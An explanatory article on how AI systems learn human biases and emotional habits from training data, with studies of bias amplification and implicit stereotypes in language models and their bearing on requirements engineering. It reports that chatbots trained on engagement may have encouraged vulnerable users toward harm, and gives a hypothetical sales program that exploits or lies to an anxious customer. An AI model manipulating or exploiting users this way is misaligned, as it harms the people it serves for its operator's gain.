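# How AI systems learn human biases and emotional patterns, and what this means for their requirements

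## How human behaviour becomes training data, and what a requirement is

In machine learning, engineers supply examples and a scoring rule, and an automatic procedure adjusts a program, called the model, until it scores well. For systems that handle language, faces or conversation, most of the examples record what people wrote, how they judged something, or how they reacted to earlier output. The examples therefore reflect those people's habits. Some of these habits are biases, which are systematic tendencies to judge against a social group or to depart from accurate or consistent reasoning. Others are emotional, such as the way a person writes when angry.

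Requirements engineering is the work of finding out, writing down, negotiating and checking what a system must do. It developed for programs that people wrote line by line. A model that learns a bias from its data does something nobody asked for, and often no written requirement ruled it out.

### Learning from text, labels and reactions

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained to predict text. Given a stretch of human writing, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that followed. Suppose writers continued "the nurse said that" with "she" 70 times in 100 and with "he" the other 30. If nothing else in the sentence helps, the model scores best overall by giving "she" a probability of 70 percent, so it learns the writers' assumption about nurses as well as their grammar.

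A model also predicts text better if it keeps track of the writer's emotions. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, gives the example of an angry customer, who writes a different message from a satisfied one. Developers later train the model to play a helpful assistant, but their instructions cannot cover every situation. Anthropic suggests that the model may fill the gaps with human patterns from its training text, including emotional responses.

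Classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, usually learn by copying labels. In emotion recognition, the labels come from people who report their own feelings or from a panel of observers. *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (2023) describes how developers then use these scores as the "ground truth" for training. If an observer makes a mistake, training treats it as a correct answer.

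A model can exaggerate a small bias in its training labels, an effect called bias amplification. Suppose observers label 100 ambiguous photographs, 53 as "sad" and 47 as "happy", with no other pattern in the labels. A model that guessed at random in the same proportions would agree with the observers about half the time (0.53² + 0.47² = 0.502), while a model that always answered "sad" would agree 53 percent of the time. The much more biased model is therefore more accurate. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, proposed that classifiers use small biases in this way to improve their accuracy, and more so when the labels are noisy. Their experiments with deliberately noisy labels supported the idea. The exaggeration occurs because the model has to give a single answer. Similarly, a language model that gave "she"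 a 70 percent probability would print "she" every time if it were set to print only the most likely word.

Developers can also reward a system for the reactions it gets, such as ratings, clicks or time spent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Anything that reliably pleases or moves people raises that score, whether or not it is accurate or good for them. For example, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that people tend to prefer answers that match their own views.

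In an early example, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) took their labels from users' behaviour instead of from paid raters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* describes their work on the Chai Research app, where chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. One version of the labels counted a reply as engaging if the user sent another message, another if the user did not press the button for a new reply, and a third if the user gave it a high star rating. A reward model trained on such labels then scored several candidate replies, and the user saw only the one with the highest score. In live tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened conversations by up to 70 percent and raised retention, the share of users who came back, by more than 30 percent.

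A label of this kind is 1 when the user keeps typing, whether a joke delighted them or a remark left a lonely person too worried to log off, so the reward model learns to favour both. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) points out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do very harmful things happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai's. This overlap involves only a handful of cases, and the paper suggests only that the engagement training could have produced the behaviour.

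Whether a model is trained to predict text, copy human labels or maximise reward, reproducing a human bias improves its score, so training will tend to keep the bias unless someone changes the data or the scoring. Developers can also test for the bias and refuse to release a system that shows it. Each of these steps depends on someone first deciding that the bias is unacceptable, and that decision should be written down as a requirement.

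### Functional, non-functional and soft requirements

Here, a requirement is a statement that someone can check of what a system must do, or how well it must do it. Glinz (2025), in *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology*, defines the word more broadly to include a need that a stakeholder perceives, even if nobody has written it down. Stakeholders are everyone who uses, runs, pays for or is affected by a system. *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, a standard handbook of software engineering, includes people whom a successful project would harm, who are easily left out of meetings.

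A functional requirement concerns something the system does. The handbook's banking example is "the balance of an account shall never be negative". A non-functional requirement sets a quality or a limit, for example that a cash machine must respond within two seconds. A soft requirement arises from people's values (lasting beliefs about what matters, such as fairness or privacy), motivations, emotions or social setting. For example, an elderly customer may need to feel unhurried at the cash machine. The bank might meet this need by setting a longer time limit in the software, or without changing the software, by having a member of staff stand nearby.

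Some requirements are harder to classify than the definitions suggest. *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* counts a requirement as functional if engineers would still have to state it for a computer with infinite speed, unlimited memory and no failures. By this test, response time is non-functional, but fairness is functional because a faster computer is no fairer. Yet most writers on machine learning classify fairness as non-functional. A team that lists it alongside response time may tune it last.

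In *The Implications of 'Soft' Requirements*, Sutcliffe, Sawyer and Bencomo (2022) proposed the term "soft requirements", which they define informally as issues attributable to people, organisations and society that may have direct or indirect implications for requirements work. They decline to draw a sharp line between soft and non-functional requirements. Their taxonomy has five categories and includes some functional requirements where these belong with the rest.

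| Category | What it covers | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual users | Values, motivations, emotions, skills, personal goals | Fairness, helpfulness, the wish to belong, customisation |
| Context of use | Conditions around the product, including trust and location | Training, explanation, the supplier's reputation, local culture |
| Product qualities | Usefulness and appeal | Fit with the task, attractive design |
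| Organisations | Values that an organisation holds as its own | Sustainability, social responsibility |
| Society | Social and political values | Equality, diversity, inclusiveness |

A soft requirement can become a feature, a measure or a form of support. Trust may lead to a badge showing membership of a reputable body, sustainability may be measured by power consumption, and other needs may be met by a training course or a help desk. Sutcliffe and colleagues also stress that many soft requirements emerge only once the product is in use, because the social setting is too complicated to predict or because people take the product into new places.

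Their main illustration is the Covid-19 contact-tracing app of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), which alerted people who had been near an infected person. A survey and interviews showed that helpfulness, social order, equality and fear of the disease mattered more to users than what the app could do. People trusted the NHS but were suspicious of the government. Some felt coerced because they needed the app to enter workplaces and social venues. False alerts then led users to reject it. *A Bayesian Network-Based Model to Understand the Role of Soft Requirements* (Garcia Paucar, Bencomo and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up on the same app, found that fear of infection was essential at first but became less relevant over time. A list of priorities drawn up at launch would therefore have gone out of date.

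The taxonomy is a checklist for thinking, and Sutcliffe and colleagues claim little more for it, describing its main benefit as "tools for thought". A more serious limitation is that one of their stated aims is to help systems win users and persuade them to stay, and Chai's reward model did very well by that standard. They do acknowledge that in persuasive software the owner's wish for profit conflicts with the customer's privacy, and that classifiers trained on large datasets may violate equality and fairness. Their remedy is negotiation between stakeholders "if possible", which helps only if the people who stand to lose take part.

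### Where learned systems strain the practice

In conventional software, an engineer can usually trace a wrong result to a line of code and that line to a requirement, but a trained model's errors can't be traced this way. In *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists and concluded that requirements engineers would have to understand performance measures well enough to state goals in terms of them, and handle new qualities such as explainability and freedom from discrimination. Four interviews are limited evidence, but later work has reached similar conclusions.

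*Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) takes up an idea from the software researcher Christian Kästner, who treats a trained model as a specification derived from data. On this view, the model's behaviour can be wrong even when the learning algorithm has no errors, because the fault can lie in the training examples rather than the code.

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, put the problem into a standard formula of the field:

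D, S ⊨ R

In the formula, D stands for the assumptions about the world, S for the specification of the system and R for the requirements. If D holds and the system behaves as S describes, then R is met. With a learned system, S is partly unknown because no one wrote the behaviour down, and much of D is unstated. One example is a car that brakes for pedestrians. The braking rule is ordinary code, but a trained model has to spot the pedestrian. Researchers used a simulator to vary the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction. They found that the car failed to brake properly in some scenes with small children, people crossing from left to right, or bad weather. A developer can then repair the system (for instance by training it on more pictures of children), state the requirement more precisely, or narrow the assumptions by declaring that the car must not drive itself in extreme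 fog.

The same formula applies to a classifier trained on human labels, where D includes the assumption that the labels are correct. If the observers chose "sad" too often, the classifier can match their labels closely and still fail a requirement to read faces accurately. A test that uses the same observers' labels as its answer key will not reveal the failure.

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) reports, citing earlier research, that qualities such as fairness have no agreed definition or scale of measurement, which also makes better requirements hard to write. For systems built on language models, it describes a growing practice of writing the requirement as a test with a fixed set of cases, a scoring guide and a pass mark, which the team runs again throughout the system's life. This makes the requirement checkable, but only for biases that somebody thought to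 put in the test set. Teams may therefore add an awareness requirement, under which the system monitors whether its other requirements are being met and raises an alert when they are not.

### Detection, exploitation and manipulation

So far the bias or emotional habit has been the system's own. A system can also act on the emotions of the person using it, and three different things can then happen that need separate requirements. For example, a customer on a heater shop's website might ask the sales assistant program three times whether a certain heater is safe and mention a fire in her last flat.

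Detection means inferring her emotions or values from what she says, does or shows. The program classifies her as anxious. The inference may be wrong, since she could just be thorough, but it can still help her if it leads the program to show the safety certificate first.

Exploitation means using the customer's anxiety to serve the shop's aim at the expense of her own. For example, the program offers her a protection plan because worried customers tend to buy it, even though it duplicates the guarantee she already has. The terms on the screen are correct and complete, and they mention the overlap. When she buys the plan, the shop profits from her fear without having lied to her.

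Manipulation means changing a person's beliefs or actions by covert means or by bypassing their judgement. For example, a program manipulates a customer if it tells her that one heater is left when the warehouse holds forty.

Detection, exploitation and manipulation can occur separately, so each needs its own check. A false stock counter that every visitor sees manipulates people without detecting anything about them, and a lie that steers a customer towards a cheaper and safer heater manipulates her without exploiting her. To check for detection, a tester can compare the program's guesses with what customers report about themselves, and ask whether they agreed to have their emotions read. To check for exploitation, the tester can send the same enquiry in calm and in anxious wording and compare the offers and prices that come back. To check for manipulation, the tester can compare the program's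 claims with the stock records, which exposes the lie about the last heater. Pressure that involves no false statement requires formal criteria of manipulation, which are harder to write.

Nobody at the shop needs to have programmed this. If the shop rewards the program for sales, and customers who write anxiously buy more protection plans, training will favour offering the plan after anxious messages. An inspector might find no "anxiety detector" in the code, but the calmly and anxiously worded enquiries would still get different offers.

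## A face classifier that exaggerated its trainers' bias

Glickman and Sharot, psychologists at University College London, traced a small bias from a group of people into a neural network, and then into a second group of people. Their experiments had 1,401 participants in total. Unlike most emotion recognition tasks, theirs had a right answer that did not depend on any observer.

The faces came from a set of 50 computer blends that ran in even steps from fully sad to fully happy. On each trial, participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were on the sad side of the midpoint, so anyone who answered "more sad" more than half the time was biased toward that answer.

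Fifty people judged 100 groups each and answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The share was 57 percent in the first block of trials and 52 percent in the later ones. Glickman and Sharot then trained a convolutional neural network, a common kind of image classifier, on all 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups, half of them sad. The network classified 65 percent as more sad.

When the researchers trained the network on the correct answers instead, it got 96 percent right and showed almost no bias. When they switched 3 percent of the correct labels to create a slight excess of "sad", its bias toward "sad" was 3 points, no more than that of the labels. Trained on random labels, 53 percent of them "sad", it answered "more sad" every time. The participants' answers fell between the correct labels and the random ones. 63 percent of them were correct, so they carried some information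 about the faces and a lot of noise.

The network trained on those answers was right 66 percent of the time, slightly more often than its trainers. It was also much more biased than they were, yet it would have met a requirement to match human accuracy.

### Why picking the likelier label exaggerates a bias

Engineers usually train classifiers on log loss, which is the language models' logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so that lower is better. Suppose the model cannot tell a large batch of face groups apart, and a share s of their labels is "sad". If the model gives "sad" the probability p, its average penalty is

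L(p) = −s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −s/p + (1 − s)/(1 − p), which is zero only where p = s. With 53 percent "sad" labels, the model learns a probability of 0.53, which matches the labellers' bias exactly. The model exaggerates that bias only when it has to give a single answer, because it then answers "sad" for every group in the batch.

Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, proved a general version of this for any calibrated model, meaning one whose predictions made with 70 percent confidence, for example, are right 70 percent of the time. The exaggeration is greatest when the inputs carry no information about the label and disappears when they identify it perfectly. In between, the exaggeration cannot exceed the average probability the model gives to wrong labels.

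A formula from Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, shows how fast it shrinks. They assume that the measurements for each label follow a bell curve, and write D for the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. If a share s of the labels is "sad", the most accurate possible classifier answers "sad" with frequency

1 − (1 − s)Φ(β + D/2) − sΦ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(s/(1 − s))/D

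and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For s = 0.53 this gives:

| Distance D between sad and happy | Labels the classifier matches | "Sad" verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no signal) | 53% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 55% |
| 3 | 93% | 53% |

The evidence in a face rarely outweighs starting odds of 53 to 47 when the signal is weak, but nearly always does when it is strong.

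The face network matched 69 percent of its training labels, which by this formula should go with about 55 percent "sad" verdicts, but it gave 65 percent. Real faces may not follow bell curves, so the gap proves little on its own, but Leino and colleagues also found a second cause of amplification that could explain part of it. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains most networks, tends to give weak clues too much weight when examples are scarce. If more of the weak clues point towards one label, the verdicts lean that way, even when the labels split evenly. In a network that predicted whether a face carried the label "attractive", removing such clues eliminated 95 percent of the bias. Five thousand examples is not many for an image classifier, so the face network may well have given weak clues too much weight too. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany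 and colleagues, 2025) shows a related result in theory, that standard training can settle on the majority's traits and that learning the minority's takes a minimum amount of further training.

The simplest remedy is to report the probability. A screen that showed "53 percent sad" would repeat the trainers' bias without exaggerating it, and would show the user that the two labels were almost equally likely. But some uses need a single label. Dong and colleagues studied a commercial file of American voters that labels most people with their most likely race. In North Carolina, it labeled 28 percent fewer voters as African American than had identified themselves that way. Choosing the most likely label caused about 12 points of the shortfall, and errors in the underlying probabilities caused the other 16. Drawing each label at random according to its probability removed the 12 points but cut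 accuracy from 84 to 78 percent. Choosing all the labels together, so that the totals matched the probabilities, also removed the 12 points but kept accuracy at 84 percent.

None of these methods corrects the bias already in the data. The face network would still have classified 53 percent of the groups as sad when 50 percent were.

A suitable requirement would be that, on a balanced test set with known answers, the share of "more sad" judgments must stay within, say, three percentage points of half. The face network would have exceeded that limit by 12 points. Where no independent answers exist, as with most commercial emotion recognition, a tester can still compare the share of "sad" judgments with the share of "sad" training labels. That would reveal the increase from 53 to 65 percent, but not the trainers' original bias.

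### What people picked up from the network

A new group of 50 people first judged face groups alone and showed no overall lean, answering "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. Then, on each of 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could change theirs. They changed it on 33 percent of the trials where the network's answer differed from theirs. Their first answers are more telling, because they gave them before seeing the network's answer for that group. These went from 51 percent "more sad" in the opening block to 61 percent in the last, as people began to classify new faces the way the network did.

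Glickman and Sharot ran the same chain with people in place of the network. Participants who studied the first group's answers and then judged new faces by themselves answered "more sad" 55 percent of the time, which was not reliably different from 53 percent. When another 50 people saw those answers, their own bias did not grow.

The network gave more biased answers than the human partners did, and participants knew it was an AI. To separate the effects of these two differences, Glickman and Sharot misled two more groups of 50 participants about where the answers came from.

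| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Average rise in "more sad" answers | Switched after a disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| Network | Another person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Another person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

Both the source and the label made the bias grow over time, but the label had a much larger effect on whether people switched their answers. People deferred about equally to anything they believed was an AI. This is a problem for any requirement that relies on disclosure, since telling people that an answer comes from an AI is supposed to make them more cautious, but here it made them more likely to defer. The wording may have contributed, because participants heard that the algorithm "was trained to perform the task", but that the supposed person had only done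 it before.

### Dots, and pictures of financial managers

A second experiment used a task that did not involve emotion. For each display, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. They worked in turn with three simple algorithms whose answers Glickman and Sharot had programmed. One was always correct, one overestimated by 25 points on average, and one made errors of about the same size in both directions. Participants always gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's.

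After working with the biased algorithm, people overestimated by 2.7 points, up from 0.6 at the start. In a longer follow-up with that algorithm alone, the overestimate reached 5.0 points. Working with the accurate algorithm improved people's own judgement. Their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5, and the gain was larger in a longer follow-up. People therefore learn whatever pattern an AI's answers contain, which can make their judgement better or worse. Learning from the AI in this way can be reasonable if they have grounds to think it is better at the task.

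Participants were poor judges of how much they had learned from the algorithms. They rated the accurate algorithm as the most influential and the biased and noisy ones about the same, although only the biased one had pushed their estimates in one direction. Glickman and Sharot also report that the biased and accurate algorithms had equal influence, but that finding deserves less weight because it compares a change in bias with a change in error, which are different quantities. Either way, asking users whether a system has influenced them is a bad test, and it is better to measure their unaided judgement before and after they use it.

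The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular program that generates pictures from written descriptions. When asked for a photograph of a financial manager, it produced a White man 85 percent of the time, though only 44 percent of financial managers in the United States are men of any race. Participants picked the most likely financial manager from six faces that differed in race and gender. They chose the White man on 32 percent of trials before seeing any generated pictures, and on 38 percent after 100 brief exposures to three of the pictures at a time. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the rate was 28 percent before and 27 percent after. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 50 people and the groups started at different rates.

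### How well the findings hold up

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, in which small errors grow as they pass between people and machines. Their face experiment went around this loop once, from people to a network and back to people. They did not train a second network on the second group's answers, so growth over many rounds is an extrapolation. An example from *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) makes it plausible. A dataset contains twice as many nurses as doctors, and a model labels new cases that then join the training data. If the model always picks the likelier label, the imbalance quickly gets worse, but if it labels a random two thirds of the cases "nurse", the ratio stays the same. Outside the laboratory, people also see other evidence, which weakens the effect. The first participants lost most of their bias just by practising. Chatbots that learn from their users' ratings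 can repeat the loop much faster.

The tasks were short and artificial. The researchers planted the bias in the dot algorithms, but the face network learned its bias from ordinary participants' honest answers, which makes the face experiment more worrying. Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that how long the effects last is an open question. Related work on image searches, described in the University of California's *Three fixes for AI's bias problem*, offers a hint. People who had searched for images showed stronger gender associations than people who had searched for text, and the difference still appeared in a test three days later.

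In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) criticizes the field for small samples, unavailable data and little preregistration (publishing the planned analysis before collecting data). He recommends believing a new result only mildly until independent, preregistered studies support it. Glickman and Sharot published their data, and their findings now have some independent support.

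The best evidence comes from three preregistered experiments in Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. Participants sorted pictures of tissue from an invented disease by the colour of most of the cells, with advice from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one kind of sample. In the third experiment, after the AI had gone, people who had used it without a warning misclassified 24 percent of those samples, compared with 6 percent for people who had never had its help. This supports the claim that people carry an AI's errors into their own later judgements, even on a task they could do almost perfectly by themselves.

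*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people, in which stereotyped advice about strangers' characters increased participants' gender stereotyping. Advice that contradicted the stereotypes was less persuasive, but it still reversed the stereotyping. The experiments measured judgements while the advice was on the screen, so the result is about following an AI rather than learning from it. *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* reports that skewed computer readings of other people's emotions shifted viewers' impressions of those people without the viewers noticing, and that the shift could be steered in either direction. Someone could therefore deliberately cause the effect that the face network had by accident.

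None of these studies repeats the face task with a network trained on people's own answers, and the original network was tiny by current standards. But larger systems also read too much into faces. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) showed pairs of artificial faces to four commercial models and asked which person was more competent or, in some experiments, more trustworthy. The models tended to pick the same faces as people do, although such judgements have little or no basis in fact. The bias was usually stronger in the three newer models, including GPT-5, than in the older GPT-4o.

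Vicente and Matute also tested a simple safeguard, a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In their second experiment, people who had read it made about half as many of the AI's characteristic errors after the AI's advice stopped as people who hadn't. In the third, the error rate on the critical samples after the advice stopped was 15 percent with the warning and 24 percent without it, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. While the AI was still giving advice in that experiment, the warning hardly helped. The error rate was 32 percent with it and 35 percent without it, compared with 4 percent for people working alone.

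## Language models that reject stereotypes but still act on them

Counting the face network's answers was enough to reveal its bias, but chatbots are harder to check because developers train them not to express prejudice. In late 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 did very well on the usual tests. It disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". When a question gave too little information to show which of two people was at fault, it correctly answered that it couldn't tell 98 percent of the time. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and seven other models less direct tests, and most of them showed stereotypes.

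### Measuring associations between words

These tests are based on psychology's Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words with two keys. Many people, including some who sincerely hold egalitarian views, sort faster when "Black" shares a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones.

In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan adapted the test to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers, or vectors, that represent words. Words that writers use in similar contexts get similar vectors. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) calls the resulting Word Embedding Association Test the most popular measure of bias in embeddings. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a word w and two sets of attribute words, A and B, the association is

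s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers per word, but this invented example uses two. "He" is (1, 0), "man" is (0.96, 0.28), "she" is (0, 1), "woman" is (0.28, 0.96), "engineer" is (0.8, 0.6) and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8). Each vector has length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers.

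| Word | he | man | she | woman | Association with male words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| engineer | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.87 − 0.70 = 0.17 |
| nurse | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.70 − 0.87 = −0.17 |

The full test adds up the scores for a set of words like "engineer" and subtracts the total for a set of words like "nurse". It then shuffles the words between the two sets many times to see how often chance produces a difference this large.

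Caliskan and her colleagues used embeddings trained on 840 billion words of text and found that male words such as "brother" and "grandfather" were closer to science words than female words were. They also compared the links between occupations and women's names with American labour statistics, as *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) describes. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) quotes their conclusion that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases".

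*Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the embedding test mixes explicit and implicit bias, because the vectors also absorb prejudices that people hold openly and write down. The difference matters for chatbots because developers mainly train them to suppress explicit bias.

### The same test as a prompt

Companies often keep their models' embeddings private, so Bai and colleagues put the test into an ordinary prompt. The model receives a shuffled list of words and two names or group labels, and has to write one of the two after each word. In one case, GPT-4 had to label 14 school subjects "girl" or "boy". It labeled five of the seven humanities and arts subjects "girl", along with biology and chemistry, and labeled the other five sciences "boy", along with philosophy and history.

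The score is the share of "girl" words that fit the stereotype, plus the share of "boy" words that fit it, minus 1. Here that is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 1 means every answer followed the stereotype, 0 means no lean either way, and −1 means every answer went against it.

The eight models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and four open models built on Meta's Llama. Bai and colleagues tested 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. When GPT-4 had to attach "black" or "white" to pleasant and unpleasant words, it almost always paired "white" with the pleasant words and "black" with the unpleasant ones. The average score across the models was 0.24. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.41 and GPT-4 scored 0.39, but the smallest Llama 2 model scored 0.03. Larger models generally showed more bias. Bai and colleagues suggest that safety training may have erased some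 associations from the small models while the large ones kept them.

The article reports bias in 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but the supplementary tables from Bai and colleagues list only 15 as consistent in the main run.

### Whether associations predict decisions

An association in a word list harms nobody directly, so Bai and colleagues also wrote a decision task for each stereotype. In one, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple running one workshop on weddings and one on management, and then decides who should lead each. Either answer is acceptable by itself, but a model that repeatedly assigns Julia the wedding workshop is biased.

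Across all tasks, the models chose the stereotyped option 65 percent of the time, where an unbiased model would have chosen it 50 percent of the time. They refused to answer about a fifth of the decision prompts but none of the word lists. The next table gives averages for some of the stereotypes.

| Stereotype | Association score | Stereotyped decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light and dark skin | 0.78 | 54% |
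| "White" and "black" with good and bad words | 0.71 | 64% |
| Men with careers, women with family | 0.36 | 74% |
| Men with science, women with humanities | 0.30 | 67% |
| White and Black people (family names; job candidates) | −0.03 | 72% |
| White and Asian people (family names; job candidates) | −0.03 | 78% |
| Straight and gay people | −0.12 | 43% |

The correlation between the two columns across all 21 stereotypes, calculated from the published averages, is about −0.1, so a stereotype's score on one test barely predicts its score on the other. For example, models showed no association between typically Black family names and unpleasant words, yet they steered Black candidates towards the lower-status job 72 percent of the time. A team that relied on the word test would have missed this hiring bias. Refusals make the comparison less certain, since only half the models answered some tasks,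 such as the "white" and "black" decision task.

Bai and colleagues do report a link, but from a different analysis, in which GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt. When its association score was one point higher, the odds of a stereotyped decision were 2.68 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 73 percent. GPT-4 made the decision with its own word list in context, so it may partly have been staying consistent with what it had just written. The decision tasks also reused the groups and words from the association test. In their supplementary material, Bai and colleagues therefore call the correlation "primarily" a sanity check, and leave open how well word associations predict other kinds of decision.

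How much bias a model shows also depends on the form of the question. When GPT-4 had to say whether a female student should study science, it said yes 91 percent of the time. The bias was much clearer when it had to give one subject to a woman and the other to a man. A forced choice turns a slight preference into a definite answer, as it did with the face network. The result is still meaningful, because employers also have to choose between candidates. Lehr and colleagues found that their models' bias about faces persisted in simulated hiring and when the models used a nine-point rating scale instead of picking one of two faces.

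### Newer models, settings and wording

The models in Bai's study date from 2023 and early 2024, and companies have since replaced them. Many newer models can reason before they answer by writing out intermediate steps. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on models from 2024 and 2025, using the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias.

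| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning removed about two thirds of the measured bias in the first two rows and almost none in the others. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning because it tests the same model with and without it, whereas the OpenAI row compares two different models.

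To find out why the scores fell, Apsel and Jones ran the test on words that have nothing to do with social groups. "Cause" and "restore" are both neutral words, but people mostly write about causing bad things and restoring good ones, and the models' answers followed that pattern. Reasoning did not reduce these associations, so it does not seem to weaken learned associations in general. More likely, it helps a model identify a stereotype that its developers trained it to avoid. Apsel and Jones also point out that the models may have become less biased only on this task. If a model identifies the word test as a test of prejudice, its score is weak evidence of how it will rank job applicants.

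Models can recognise the problem when prompted to look. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT took the word test, was asked the question in the title, and immediately pointed out the bias in its answers. In a pilot by Bai and colleagues, telling GPT-4 to treat all groups equally lowered its average score from 0.40 to 0.24.

Reminding a model of the groups involved can also increase its bias. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) gave seven models words from standard Dutch and from Straattaal, a street language that developed among young people of many backgrounds. The models had to match the words with names typical of people with or without a migration background. All seven made the stereotypical matches more often than not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from late 2025, were among the most biased, while Qwen3-30B showed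 very little bias. When the prompt explicitly named the language varieties and ethnic groups, the bias scores rose, coming close to the maximum of 1 for the larger models.

Part of this may be factual knowledge. Straattaal really is associated with young people from migrant families, and a model that has learned this association will match the words and names correctly once the prompt makes the task clear. A high score can therefore come from interpreting the question correctly. The results for Black and White people in Bai's study are similarly ambiguous. The labels "black" and "white" produced strong bias while family names produced none, perhaps because the names are weak signals of race or because English uses darkness as a metaphor for bad things. Apsel and Jones suggest that this metaphor explains the results for skin tone, where reasoning made the least difference.

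A low score is also hard to interpret. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that only some models show such associations under controlled conditions, but warns against treating neutral-looking output as proof that a model has no bias.

### When a stereotype matches the statistics

In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, Jessica Hullman (2024) found an early version of Bai's study well done but unsurprising. A model learns an enormous number of correlations from text, and later training adjusts its responses only to the kinds of prompts it covered. Someone who tries enough other prompts will find bias, and since researchers haven't agreed on which prompts to sample, it isn't hard to produce a large effect.

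Her other objection is that removing associations can make a model less accurate about the world. Women probably do more yoga than men, for example, and a model without this association would miss that. Even some offensive associations are useful, because they carry information about history or the stereotypes themselves. Bai and colleagues partly agree. They do not necessarily want a model with no associations, since it could not recognise stereotypes.

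This is a good argument against requiring a score of zero on the word test, but it does not excuse the decisions. Suppose that 60 percent of the people who would rather run a wedding workshop are women. We can infer very little from this figure about what Julia wants, and a model that picks the woman every time exaggerates the difference. An employer who relied on such a figure in a job decision would be judging the applicant by her group, even if the figure were accurate.

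Hullman proposes judging bias on tasks people are likely to give a model, such as ranking CVs, and comparing the model with whoever would otherwise do the work. That seems right, and it would settle much of the argument about wording, because the tests would use the product's actual prompts.

### Biases of reasoning

A model can also be inconsistent in ways unrelated to social groups. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models with people on omission bias, the tendency to prefer doing nothing even when acting would be better. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that in the first of four studies, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans from a representative sample answered 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing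 at work, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group.

The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did in the moral dilemmas. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives figures for questions about helping others, such as one about a person who hates a job that helps many others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99 percent of the time when it meant leaving things as they were.

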